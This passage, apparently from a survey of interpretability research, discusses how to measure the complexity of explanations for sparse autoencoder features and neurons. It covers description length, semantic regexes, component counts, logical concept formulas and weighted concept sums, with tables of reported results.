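Minimising description length can also make SAEs less likely to split a concept into needless variants. Suppose that two properties, A and B, each occur on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. An SAE could learn one feature for each property, or three features that never fire together, for A alone, B alone and both at once. Splitting into three reduces the average number of active features per token from 0.20 to 0.19 but raises the description length from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token, so it is better under a sparsity penalty and worse under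 MDL. If A and B occurred together on 9% of tokens instead of 1%, splitting would reduce the description length to 0.598 bits per token, and a feature for the combination would be worthwhile under MDL. Ayonrinde and colleagues prove that splitting of this kind always lowers the average number of active features, whether or not the combination is common.

None of these bits measure the text that a person reads. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they treat the activations and directions themselves as the explanation, and that a full account would also have to put them into natural language. An SAE with 25,000 features has the same description length whether its labels are one word or a page long, and whether or not they are correct. A shorter code for activations might lead to features that are easier to label, as the pen strokes suggest, but that hypothesis would need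 its own test.

The later paper *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) uses description length in the same way to compare ordinary SAEs with a method that groups directions into blocks and switches each block on or off as a unit. On activations from the image model DINOv3, the block method needed fewer bits than the SAE at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and the description was shortest with two to four directions per block. Much of the saving comes from having fewer units to identify. But a block of three directions can vary in three ways, while an ordinary feature varies in one, so a complete explanation of the block in words could well be longer.

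### One feature per data point

The extreme dictionary in the GPT-2 example points to a general objection. It has a separate feature for every data point, so only one feature is active for each input. This makes the description of each input as short as possible, but the dictionary as a whole is just a copy of the data.

The per-token figures for GPT-2 hide this because they leave out the decoder. Ayonrinde and colleagues justify that by noting that the decoder's cost is fixed while the cost of the activations grows with the data, so on enough data the activations dominate. This holds only if the dictionary stays the same size. Suppose that someone wants to send a million of GPT-2's activation lists, with 768 numbers in each, and needs 7 bits for every number in the lists and in the decoder:

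| Code | Bits per list | Bits for the dictionary | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations sent directly | 5,376 | 0 | 5.38 billion |
| SAE with 25,000 features | 1,405 | 134 million | 1.54 billion |
| One feature per list | 20 | 5.38 billion | 5.40 billion |

With one feature per list, the sender needs only 20 bits to say which of the million features is active, about a seventieth of what the SAE needs. But the total message is slightly longer than the uncompressed activations. A new list of activations would also need a new feature, so the code has no regularities to reuse.

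Bushnaq and colleagues raise the same objection for their own method, which splits a network's weights, instead of its activations, into components so that each input needs only a few of them. They point out that someone could invent a separate component for every training example, built to produce the right output on that example and marked as unimportant on all others. Each example would then need just one component, and the network's outputs would be exactly right. But the components would amount to "a giant lookup table of the training dataset" and reveal nothing about how the network works.

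Their remedy is a stricter test. If a component is unimportant for an input, removing all, part or none of it, in any combination with the other unimportant components, should not change the output. The invented components fail because leaving in the ones made for other examples would disrupt the calculation. The test also means that explanations of single inputs can combine into an explanation of many inputs. Their own components only partly pass. The output held up moderately well against a search of about 20 steps for the most damaging combination, but after 320 steps it was very different from the original.

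Even a decomposition that passed completely would not settle which kind of description should be short. Bushnaq and colleagues write that the number of bits needed to describe the weights in use is only a stand-in for the number needed to describe the computation. They say the field has no general measure of how simple a component's computation is, and call developing one an open problem.

### Compositional description length

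Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose a measure that includes the reader. They represent a network as a diagram of parts connected by wires, and define its compositional description length as the sum of two costs:

- The structural cost is the number of bits needed to describe the diagram, plus the bits needed to describe what each part computes.
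- The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate what the parts do to concepts that the reader already has.

The structural complexity depends only on the network and how researchers divided it up, so a computer can calculate it and try to reduce it. The interpretation complexity differs between readers and is greater when the parts behave unlike anything the reader knows.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum is an upper bound on the length of the shortest description of the explanation itself. Anyone with a description of the network's behaviour and a method for translating behaviour into human terms can produce the explanation, so the explanation needs no more bits than those two things together. The behaviour follows from the parts and how they connect, so describing it needs no more bits than describing the diagram and the parts. Adding the bits for the translation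 method to those for the diagram and the parts gives the sum.

The upper bound on an explanation's length can fall without the explanation improving. For example, the bound might fall from 2,000 bits to 1,500 when the explanation only ever needed 400. The theorem also applies to explanations of a whole network or circuit, so it doesn't give a length for a single feature's label.

Gauderis and colleagues calculate the structural cost for a small network that takes in 64 numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. They charge 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each part or wire:

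| Way of dividing the network | Parts and wires | Weights | Structural cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large part | 3 | 256 | 2,096 bits |
| Animal and colour share an early part | 10 | 208 | 1,824 bits |
| Animal and colour are separate | 9 | 200 | 1,744 bits |

The network that separates the two tasks has the shortest description and is also the easiest to explain. Gauderis and colleagues say that the exact number of bits assigned to each item matters less than the direction of the result. This holds for the last two rows, because the separated version has fewer weights, parts and wires. But the first row's ranking depends on the number chosen. If each part or wire took more than about 75 bits instead of 16, the undivided network would need the fewest bits of the three for its structure, although it explains the least.

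In the example, separating the tasks saves 80 bits of structure, so it shortens the total description only if it adds at most 80 bits to the interpretation cost, the bits needed to relate the parts to human concepts. Gauderis and colleagues call this condition the parsimony criterion. They argue that separation does not raise the interpretation cost in this example, but they don't quantify it, and they note that researchers have explored it much less than the structural cost.

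They propose designing the code for structure so that a structure encoded in fewer bits is never harder to interpret. Any compression then satisfies the criterion. But designing such a code requires knowing which structures people find easier, and nobody has measured this. They also concede that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power and so model human readers poorly.

They also treat accuracy differently than the two-part code does. Because the network is fully known, they set a minimum level of faithfulness and look for the simplest explanation that meets it, instead of adding errors and length together. In the invented example, a limit of 100 bits of unpredicted activity per 10,000 tokens would rule out the short label, however few words it had.

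### How bits depend on the reader's vocabulary

Grünwald warns that a two-part code has no standard way to encode the hypothesis. The same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, which puts the whole procedure "in danger of becoming arbitrary". The second part of the code doesn't have this problem, because once a hypothesis assigns probabilities to the data, there is only one reasonable way to count the bits needed to encode the data.

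For the invented feature, a small change in how English is encoded can reverse the result. The short label had the lower total, 342 bits to 382. If a more efficient code encoded all text in 20% fewer bits, the label would take 24 bits and the long explanation 240. The totals would then be 336 and 322, so the long explanation would have the lower total, even though its wording and predictions had not changed.

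A choice of code can shorten explanations only so far. According to *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), at most 2ᵏ hypotheses can have a description of k bits or fewer in a standard type of code. At 30 bits that allows about a billion explanations, more than enough to give each of the 34 million features in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet a different one. At 10 bits it allows 1,024. A code that makes some explanations shorter must therefore make others longer, so choosing a code means deciding in advance which explanations are likely.

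A reader's vocabulary works similarly, with short names for things the reader often mentions. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, ask what it would be like to lack the word "house" and have to describe the concept every time. Chess players use words such as "fork" and "pin" to keep their discussions short. A chess player can understand the five-word label "responds to forks in chess", but someone who doesn't play would also need to be told that a fork is a move by which one piece attacks two or more others at once.

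Hewitt and colleagues argue that people will need new words for concepts that AI systems have and people lack. A new word shortens every later explanation that uses it, but somebody has to define it first. If the definition takes 300 bits and the word takes 16, labeling one feature with the word takes 316 bits, compared with 300 for giving the description directly. Labeling ten features takes 460 bits instead of 3,000. The saving depends on reuse, which is why they expect useful words to be general enough to apply often but specific enough to be informative.

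The 300 bits cover only sending the definition, and learning a concept can take far more effort than reading its definition. Hewitt and colleagues cite a project that taught four top grandmasters chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays better than any human. The grandmasters learned the concepts, but they already knew more about chess than almost anyone else. In their own demonstration, Hewitt and colleagues taught new words to a language model, including one that controls the length of its answers, so the demonstration gives no estimate of how much effort a person needs to learn a word.

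Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data, partly solves the problem of choosing a code. Its value differs by no more than a constant between any two general-purpose programming languages. The constant is the same for all data, so it hardly matters for very long sequences. Grünwald points out that this guarantee is of little use for small samples, where the result can depend on arbitrary details of the language. Feature labels are such samples, since a constant of even a few hundred bits would far exceed the length of a 30-bit label. Kolmogorov complexity also cannot be computed in general, because no program can find the shortest program for every set of data.

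The practical form of MDL uses a more limited language, in which the shortest description can always be calculated. Boggust and colleagues' notation could be a starting point, because it builds every description from a few types of parts. But someone would still have to decide how many bits to assign to the words inside the brackets, and whether `[:field copula:]` should take as many bits as `[:field musician:]`.

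## Counting components and judging how complex each one is

Readers must decide where one part of an explanation ends and the next begins before they can judge how complex each part is, but English doesn't mark these boundaries. Slides by Boggust and colleagues show a feature that an explainer described as "verbs related to journalism that denote the act of covering or reporting events". One reader might count two parts, a kind of verb and a subject area, while another might count five: verbs, journalism, covering, reporting and events. It is also unclear whether "reported" activates the feature, because the activating examples contain only "covered" and "covering".

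Two readers can count the components of an explanation differently and both be right, so their counts can't be compared. The usual remedy is to write explanations in a format that makes the components explicit.

### Formats with explicit parts

The graphs that Foote and colleagues built for neurons are an early format of this kind. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) applies an improved version to SAE features and describes each feature as a collection of short token sequences with wildcards (gaps that other tokens can fill). The method also adds a padding token at the start of a text to check whether the feature depends on a token's position. A computer can search a large text corpus for these patterns, so estimating precision takes much less work than it does for an English explanation, where a judge has to read every passage. But the format can express much less than English.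 For example, describing a feature that fires on colours would require a separate sequence for every colour word.

Ma and colleagues propose a structured format that builds explanations from components, because automatic explanations tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. They combine the format with a tree-based explainer that refines its explanations step by step, and they report that both improve the quality of explanations. They also analyse how the complexity and polysemanticity of features change across a model's layers. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, also replace single-pass explanation, using an AI agent that actively investigates the feature.

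Explanations are easier to revise when they are split into separate components. If "lengths of prison sentences" turns out to be right about lengths of time but wrong about prisons, an explainer can replace the prison component and keep the rest. If the explanation were a free-form sentence, the explainer would usually have to rewrite all of it.

### The semantic regex language

Boggust and colleagues created a formal language with explicit rules for what counts as a component. They call its descriptions semantic regexes, after the regular expressions programmers use to search text. They developed it by looking through thousands of features on Neuronpedia and adding an element whenever they found a recurring pattern the language couldn't yet express. They stopped when it could describe every feature they had examined.

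Three of the elements match words or phrases:

- A symbol matches an exact string. `[:symbol color:]` matches "color" in "a splash of color".
- A lexeme matches all the forms of a word. `[:lexeme color:]` matches "color", "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches anything in a category. `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

The other four limit or combine them:

- A context restricts a match to one subject. `@{:context politics:}([:field color:])` matches "a blue state" but not "blue skies".
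- A sequence puts one element directly after another. `[:lexeme color:][:field color:]` matches "colored yellow".
- An alternation, written with a vertical bar, allows either of two elements. `[:field color:]([:symbol and:]|[:symbol or:])[:field color:]` matches "black and white" and "green or yellow".
- A question mark makes an element optional. `[:symbol a:][:field color:]?[:field flower:]` matches "a red rose" and "a daisy".

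Boggust and colleagues measure a description's complexity by counting its symbols, lexemes, fields and contexts. The description of "a blue state" has two components, and the one for "black and white" has four. They don't count sequences, alternations or question marks as components.

The journalism feature shows how a translation works. "Covered" and "covering" are forms of one word, so the core of the description is `[:lexeme cover:]`. The English explanation limits the feature to journalism, which excludes phrases such as "snow covered the road", so the translation needs a context as well:

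`@{:context journalism:}([:lexeme cover:])`

The formal description drops "verbs" and "the act of" because they add no condition. It also drops "reporting", which implies that "reported" will not activate the feature. If it does, the lexeme should be replaced with a field. The English sentence is compatible with either prediction, but anyone writing the description in the formal language has to choose one, which a test can then check.

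Boggust and colleagues have GPT-4o-mini write each description from the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly, with the activating words marked. They instruct it to look first for an exact phrase, then for forms of a word, then for a category, and to use "the fewest components" that describe the pattern precisely. It should add a context only if all the passages share a topic that the rest of the description doesn't already imply. The count is therefore the number of components in the shortest description this model found, and a better explainer might find a shorter one.

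### Accuracy, length and consistency

Counting components is only useful if the descriptions are accurate. In their comparison with two methods that produce English, Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as explainer and judge throughout. OpenAI's original method gives the explainer five passages per feature, and EleutherAI's gives it 20. These are the simple averages over the three sets of SAE features, one for GPT-2 small and two for Gemma-2-2B:

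| Test | OpenAI's method | EleutherAI's method | Semantic regexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity: do texts written from the description activate the feature? | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Detection: can the judge pick out active passages? | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Fuzzing: can the judge tell whether the right tokens are marked? | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Responsiveness: do the judge's ratings rise with activation? | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
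| Purity: do the judge's top-rated passages activate the feature? | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Faithfulness: does the description fit what the model writes when researchers amplify the feature? | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

The clarity scores are consistent with the claim that semantic regexes perform on par with English explanations, and on most tests semantic regexes match or beat OpenAI's older method. But EleutherAI's method has the higher average in 17 of the 18 individual comparisons, and its lead on purity ranges from 0.12 to 0.19. The claim rests on a statistical test with a 5% margin.

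Some of this gap may come from the judge rather than the descriptions. GPT-4o-mini was trained on a great deal of English but had only a short definition and a few examples of the formal language, and Boggust and colleagues saw it misinterpret some elements. But a stronger model didn't remove the gap. When they used GPT-4o as explainer and judge on 520 GPT-2 features, semantic regexes scored 0.74 on purity and EleutherAI's method scored 0.86. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 0.68 and 0.81. The explainers also received different numbers of passages, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the language.

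The differences in length are much clearer. The median explanation is 41 characters for semantic regexes, 55 for OpenAI's method and 139 for EleutherAI's. EleutherAI's explanations are longer partly because its prompt asks for an explanation that "thoroughly encapsulates" the patterns and is also concise.

The spread of lengths matters more than the median for measuring complexity. The middle half of semantic regexes runs from 19 to 59 characters, so the upper end is about three times the lower. For the English methods, the same ranges are 119 to 166 and 46 to 66 characters, and the upper end is only about 1.4 times the lower. English explanations vary little in length from feature to feature, so their length is a poor guide to a feature's complexity. Semantic regexes vary more, and some of that variation could reflect real differences between features.

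Some of it is also noise. Boggust and colleagues took five features from each layer of GPT-2 small and had each method describe every feature five times, using a different random sample of activating passages each time. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for OpenAI's method and 0% for EleutherAI's. Boggust and colleagues consider this consistency useful for finding duplicate features. For example, two Gemma features in different layers both fire on "Advertisement" and share the description `[:symbol Advertisement:]`, while their English labels are "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers".

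The test counts only exact matches, which puts long English sentences at a disadvantage because two of them can mean the same thing in different words. A new sample of passages changed the semantic regex for the same feature about two-thirds of the time. The number of components doesn't always change with the wording, but one description of each feature isn't enough to rank two features by complexity.

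The language also allows several correct descriptions of one feature. For example, `[:symbol German:]` has one component and `@{:context Germany:}([:symbol German:])` has two, although the context adds almost nothing. The rules don't specify whether `[:symbol fruit:]` includes the capitalized "Fruit", so the explainer sometimes adds a second symbol for it.

### What makes one component harder than another

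A plain count treats every component as equally complex. The descriptions below, most of which come from Boggust and colleagues, have one or two components each, but they differ in other ways:

| Description | Components | Most abstract part | Text needed to recognise a match | Do the parts depend on each other? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[:symbol on:]` | 1 | exact string | one word | only one part |
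| `[:field color:]` | 1 | category | one word | only one part |
| `[:field copula:]` | 1 | category | one word | only one part |
| `[:lexeme expect:][:symbol to:]` | 2 | forms of a word | two words | yes |
| `@{:context prison sentences:}([:field duration:])` | 2 | category | a passage | yes |
| `[:field clothing:]` or `[:field Ernest:]` | 2 | category | one word | no |

The language captures differences in abstraction best. Matching a symbol requires only comparing strings, matching a lexeme requires some grammar, and matching a field requires knowing what words mean. But abstract components aren't always harder for people. Most readers find "colours" easier to understand and remember than an arbitrary string of characters.

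A feature with an abstract label can also turn out to be simple. *SAEExplainer* describes a feature that an existing label attributes to third-person singular verbs. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the feature, which actually responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. In the formal language, the wrong label would be a single field, while the correct description needs a symbol and a context. The wrong label therefore has fewer components but is more abstract. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* raises the same doubt about features that seem to represent reasoning. In the settings it examines, SAEs can favour simple patterns that merely occur alongside reasoning, and steering the model with such features barely changed its benchmark results.

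Dependence on context can make a feature complex even when every word in its description is simple. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) measures this dependence without using an explanation. It takes the text that activates a feature most strongly and gives the model only the last token, then the last two, then the last three, until the activation reaches 90% of its maximum. A feature for the word "on" should need one token. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* gives an example of a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". "Stop" alone doesn't activate it, so it needs at least two words.

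The paper uses this measure to study a type of SAE designed to devote fewer of its features to single tokens. More of the features in these SAEs needed three or more tokens than in comparable ordinary SAEs. This is evidence that they depend more on context, but a feature can depend on a long stretch of text and still be easy to explain. A feature that fires on the last word of a standard copyright notice might need twenty tokens, but "the end of a copyright notice" would explain it. Irony can need just as much text, and a reader has to understand that text to recognise the irony.

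Interaction between components is a separate source of difficulty. Someone who reads that a feature responds to clothing or to the name Ernest can learn the two halves separately and make correct predictions with either one alone. With the prison description, a reader has to check both conditions together. "Four years" in "spent four years living in California" is a duration but doesn't match, and neither does a passage about prison that mentions no length of time. Ayonrinde and colleagues' condition of independent additivity, under which an explanation of several features is roughly the sum of separate explanations, applies between features and isn't guaranteed to hold between the components of a single feature's explanation.

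The description doesn't show how familiar its concepts are to the reader. The table has identical entries for `[:field color:]` and `[:field copula:]`, but a reader who has never studied grammar would need a definition only for "copula". This complexity depends on the reader, so no measurement of the network can detect it. Unfamiliar notation adds a smaller difficulty, although the 24 AI experts in a user study by Boggust and colleagues mostly understood it after brief instructions.

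A single score would need weights for all four sources. One option is to assign each component a number of bits. For whole SAEs, Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that description length gives a principled way to choose the width, makes the resulting explanation unique, and reduces needless splitting. For single explanations, a rare category could be assigned more bits than a common one. Bit counts alone would not capture the effort of checking two conditions together, and researchers would need experiments with readers to learn how much weight to give that effort.

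### Many simple parts or one hard part

A high component count can mean that a feature responds to one complicated thing or to several unrelated simple things, as with the neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. That neuron's description needs four components, but most readers could learn each one quickly. A feature for irony might need only one component, but readers could argue at length about which passages match it.

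If a feature is polysemantic, researchers can look for a better way to divide the network's activity, so that each part gets its own feature. If the feature represents a single difficult concept, dividing it might destroy what makes it useful, and a definition or more examples would help readers more.

The way the components are connected gives a first indication of which case applies. Sequences and contexts join conditions that must all hold, so they usually describe one thing more precisely. Alternations join conditions that can hold separately, so polysemanticity shows up there. But an alternation can also list members of one category, as in "red or blue or green". *SAEVerbalizer* handles this with a scoring rule for the model that filters its explanations. The rule accepts a comma-separated list only if the items describe one property of the marked words, and it gives an unrelated list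 a low score. A shared topic in the surrounding sentences doesn't count as such a property.

It can be hard to decide whether a list describes a single concept. "Dog or cat" looks like two concepts until someone thinks of "pet". Semantic regexes fail for strongly polysemantic features. Boggust and colleagues give an example that joins "by", an opening bracket, "last", "then" and several more symbols in one alternation under the context "syntax". A reader learns almost nothing from this description, even though each component is as simple as the language allows.

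The count can also miss polysemanticity, because the explainer receives only the ten passages that activate the feature most strongly and can miss meanings that appear only at weaker activations. A polysemantic feature would then get a short description and look simple.

Better training can't always remove polysemanticity without making an SAE worse in other ways. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) proves that a stricter limit on polysemanticity worsens either the best rate (the number of bits in the code) or the best distortion (the error in the reconstruction) that an SAE can achieve. In the paper's toy model, the best amount of polysemanticity depends on how often concepts occur together in the data. If two concepts usually appear together, one feature for both can be efficient even when a person would want them separate. An accurate explanation of that feature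 needs two parts, one for each concept.

The paper also works out how any valid measure of polysemanticity should behave, then checks existing measures on SAEs for Gemma and GPT-2. Automated interpretability scores based on language models did worse than far simpler measures. The paper didn't test component counts, but they also depend on a language model's description, so they need the same check before anyone uses them to measure polysemanticity.

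### How complexity changes across layers

Single descriptions are unreliable, but averages over many features can show trends. Boggust and colleagues generated semantic regexes for 1,000 features in every layer of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B, using the same three sets of SAEs. The average number of components rose with depth, as single-component descriptions became less common and sequences and alternations became more common. Later layers also had fewer lexemes and more fields. A typical simple description is `[:symbol left:]`, while a more complex one has "left" followed by "right" in the context of political affiliations.

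This result agrees with earlier research that found more abstract representations in later layers, and the method doesn't require a separate experiment for each feature. But the average combines different sources of complexity. A rise in sequences suggests greater dependence on nearby words, a rise in fields suggests greater abstraction, and a rise in alternations could mean more polysemanticity. The explainer might also use more components for later layers because the passages that activate those features have less obviously in common.

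Accuracy scores don't follow the same trend. Puri and colleagues evaluated descriptions from several layers of Gemma-2-2B and found that layer 12, near the middle of the model's 26 layers, was the hardest to interpret. They inspected 50 of its features by hand and found a high degree of polysemanticity. *SAEExplainer* likewise had its lowest scores at intermediate layers of the larger Gemma-2-9B. If component counts measured how hard features are to explain, the last layers should be the hardest. The results make more sense if later features tend to be more abstract and middle ones are more often mixtures, but nobody has measured both properties on the same features.

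### A complex feature or a missing word

A long description can result from a gap in the description language. Suppose a feature fires on every day of the week except Thursday. Semantic regexes have no way to write "not", so the description would need six symbols, one for each of the other days, such as `[:symbol Monday:]`. Adding a "not" to the language would reduce the count to two components, the category of days of the week and the exception, without any change in the feature. The language also lacks an element for position, so it cannot directly describe a feature that fires only on the first token of a text. The older wildcard patterns could record this kind of dependence.

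Counting components can also make complex features look simple, because a field can contain any phrase the explainer chooses. In a worked example from the prompt that Boggust and colleagues use, `[:field human rights legislation:]` is supposed to cover passages about sending individuals back, protecting asylum seekers and putting pressure on the Dutch authorities. It counts as one component, the same as `[:symbol on:]`. An explainer could similarly rewrite `[:field political title:][:field last name:]` as the single field "last names of politicians after their titles", which halves the count without changing the meaning. A prompt that rewards the fewest components encourages the explainer to do this.

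Component counts are meaningful only within one language, and only if its rules limit what can go inside a component. Describing the same features in two languages, for example with and without "not", helps show whether a long description is due to the feature or the language. If the description is long in both, the feature is the more likely cause. If adding one word to the language makes the description short, it was long because the language lacked that word.

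Researchers can also measure features without any explanation, as *Tokenized SAEs* does with the shortest activating text. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* argues that when every score depends on a sentence written by a language model, it is hard to separate how interpretable the feature is from the quality of the explanation and its scoring. The paper therefore adapts existing methods to work without an explanation. Such measures avoid the problem of vocabulary, but each captures only some of what makes a feature hard to explain.

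The two causes are hard to separate in practice, as results from larger SAEs show. Puri and colleagues compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the same model and found that the larger one didn't have better-matching descriptions. They suggest that it divides concepts more finely, which makes the exact concept harder for the explainer to put into words. Boggust and colleagues' results fit this idea. Clarity fell for all three methods between the smaller and larger Gemma SAEs, from 0.57 to 0.47 for semantic regexes and from 0.59 to 0.45 for EleutherAI's English, while detection scores changed by no more than 0.01. A judge could still recognise the active passages, but texts written from the descriptions were less likely to activate the features, which is what we would expect if the descriptions were too broad. Clarity fell for both English and semantic regexes, so the notation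 isn't the cause. The narrower features may depend on more context, or they may be simple concepts that have no everyday name.

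## How much accuracy a longer explanation buys

One way to measure how much accuracy a longer explanation adds is to lengthen a single feature's explanation step by step and measure the accuracy each time. Logical formulas suit this well because their length is the number of concepts they contain, and a computer can check them against labelled data without interpreting English. Mu and Andreas (2020) used formulas this way in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, for neurons in an image network and a language network.

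### Formulas that grow one concept at a time

The image network recognises scenes such as kitchens and corridors. Mu and Andreas studied the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer, using images with labels for each pixel. The labels cover 1,105 concepts, including "water", "bed" and "blue". For each neuron, they marked the 0.5% of pixels where it was most active. An earlier method, Network Dissection, explains a neuron with the single concept whose pixels have the highest IoU with the marked ones.

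Mu and Andreas allowed explanations to join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. "(Water OR river) AND NOT blue" has three concepts, so its formula length is 3. There are far too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which keeps only a few promising candidates at each step:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Extend each of the ten with every concept, using OR, AND, or AND NOT, and score the results.
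3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat step 2 until the maximum length.

Each round scores about 33,000 formulas. For one neuron, the best formulas at three maximum lengths were:

| Maximum length | Formula | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | auditorium | 0.094 |
| 3 | auditorium OR indoor movie theatre OR indoor proscenium theatre | 0.177 |
| 10 | the three above, plus silver screens, conference centres, blackboards and lecture rooms, minus ceilings and floors | 0.230 |

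The longest formula excludes ceilings twice because the labels added after the first exclusion, blackboards and lecture rooms, include some ceiling pixels. Mu and Andreas summarised the same neuron in one word, "screens". The formula is long partly because it can express that idea only by combining the available labels.

Adding a concept raises the score more easily than one might expect. Suppose that a formula and a neuron overlap on I pixels, and that U pixels belong to at least one of them, so the IoU is I/U. A new concept joined with OR brings in h hits, where the neuron is active, and f false alarms, where it isn't. The hits were already part of U, so the new score is

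(I + h) / (U + f)

Adding a concept to an explanation raises its IoU whenever the ratio of hits to false alarms among the pixels it adds is greater than the current IoU. At an IoU of 0.06, a concept helps if it adds more than 6 hits per 100 false alarms, so it can help even if 94% of the pixels it adds are false alarms. The required ratio rises with the IoU, which is one reason later concepts add less.

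The average IoU over all 512 neurons rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, a 68% increase, with diminishing returns after that. Mu and Andreas also list the formulas for the first 40 neurons, without selecting the best. The average IoU over 28 of these is 0.059 at length 1, 0.088 at length 3, and 0.102 at length 10. The first two extra concepts add about 0.014 each, and the next seven add about 0.002 each.

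Some formulas don't use the full length allowed. One neuron's score rises from 0.057 for "vineyard" to 0.127 for "vineyard OR orchard OR corn field". When the limit was ten concepts, the search only repeated "vineyard" and excluded hedges, which raised the score to 0.133.

The size of the gain also doesn't show whether a neuron is polysemantic. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons by hand and found that 31% were polysemantic, while 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts. Among the 28 neurons above, the eight they labelled polysemantic gained about 0.04 from the extra length, much like the rest. A long list of "OR" terms doesn't necessarily mean that a neuron is polysemantic, and the same is true of alternations in semantic regexes. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" describes a neuron that detects vertical rails, which the images have no label for.

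The language network gets two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The concepts are mostly single facts about wording, such as whether "sleeping" appears in the second sentence. The IoU kept rising beyond 30 concepts, probably because a formula often has to list related words one by one. One neuron's formula includes "eating", "sitting", "sleeping" and "sits". Mu and Andreas added an operator that covers the five words closest in meaning to a given word, which shortens some of these lists without changing the neuron.

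A higher IoU in the language network doesn't always mean a better explanation. Mu and Andreas report one five-concept formula that scores 0.586, far above most of the others they show, but it mainly requires the first sentence to contain a noun. Most sentences do, so the formula is very broad, and they describe the neuron's function as unclear.

Short formulas can still be accurate enough to use. A three-concept formula showed that a neuron that supports the answer "swimming hole" responds to water that isn't blue. When Mu and Andreas made the water in a picture blue, the network's answer changed to "grotto".

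### Formulas that are provably the best

Beam search can miss the best formula, because the best combination may start from a concept that scored poorly alone. The curve might therefore flatten because the search misses better long formulas. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026) tested this in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* with an algorithm that always finds the best formula. For each unfinished formula, it calculates upper and lower limits on the IoU that any extension could reach. It discards a formula once its upper limit falls below another's lower limit, and stops when no remaining formula could be better.

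They compared the results with beam search for three image networks, using formulas of up to three concepts and a dataset where concepts often overlap. The IoU columns cover only the neurons for which the two methods gave different formulas:

| Network | Neurons with a different formula | IoU, beam search | IoU, best formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
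| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

Beam search often missed the best formula but rarely lost much accuracy. Averaged over all neurons, including those where the methods agreed, it lost less than 0.001 in each network, far less than the roughly 0.03 that Mu and Andreas's neurons gained between one and three concepts. This may not hold at ten concepts, where an early mistake affects more of the formula and beam search cannot go back to correct it.

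Some of the improvements needed no extra length. For one neuron, "(table OR sink) AND white" scored 0.036, while "(white AND table) OR sink" scored 0.040 with the same three concepts. In other cases, the two formulas scored the same but meant different things. Beam search described one neuron as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that ball pits in dining rooms don't activate it, but the dataset has none to test this. The optimal algorithm's formula, "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", applies the exclusion only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms.

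La Rosa and Gilpin limit the length because they assume that "long explanations would not aid user understanding". Their algorithm also needs the limit, because it rules out formulas by estimating how much accuracy further concepts could add. With unlimited length, that estimate would approach a perfect score for every formula, and the algorithm could no longer rule any out. The search space grows exponentially with the maximum length. Even in the three-concept comparison, the algorithm took about 96 minutes per neuron on the hardest dataset, roughly the same as ordinary beam search.

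### Weighted sums of concepts

A logical formula predicts only whether a neuron's activity is above a high threshold, not how it varies below that threshold. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that this leaves out most of what neurons do. They switched off neurons in an image network one at a time and measured the effect on the network's answers. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%.

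They therefore explain a neuron with a weighted sum of concepts:

predicted activation = w₁ × P(dog) + w₂ × P(pet) + …

Each P is the probability that the concept is present in the image, and each w measures how much that concept contributes. The probabilities come from human labels or from SigLIP, a model that scores how well text matches an image. To choose the concepts, a program first fits weights to the whole list while pushing most weights towards zero. It then builds a short explanation from the concepts with the largest weights. It adds a concept only if that raises the correlation with the real activations by more than 0.02 on images it didn't use for fitting, and it stops at ten concepts.

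The 0.02 threshold explicitly penalizes length, much as a two-part code does by counting the bits needed for extra text. Lowering it would produce longer and more complete explanations.

Oikarinen and Weng compared these explanations with CLIP-Dissect, a method that gives each neuron one label based on the images that activate it most. They measured correlation on separate test images, with a second SigLIP model as the judge:

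| Network | Correlation, one label | Correlation, weighted concepts | Average number of concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.377 | 4.68 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.221 | 0.437 | 4.25 |
| VGG-16 | 0.230 | 0.497 | 6.08 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.172 | 0.349 | 1.82 |
| ViT-L/32 | 0.055 | 0.218 | 1.51 |

Extra concepts cannot explain the whole improvement. In ViT-B/16, the correlation doubled even though explanations used fewer than two concepts on average. The two methods also choose concepts differently, and only the weighted sums are meant to predict the full range of activity.

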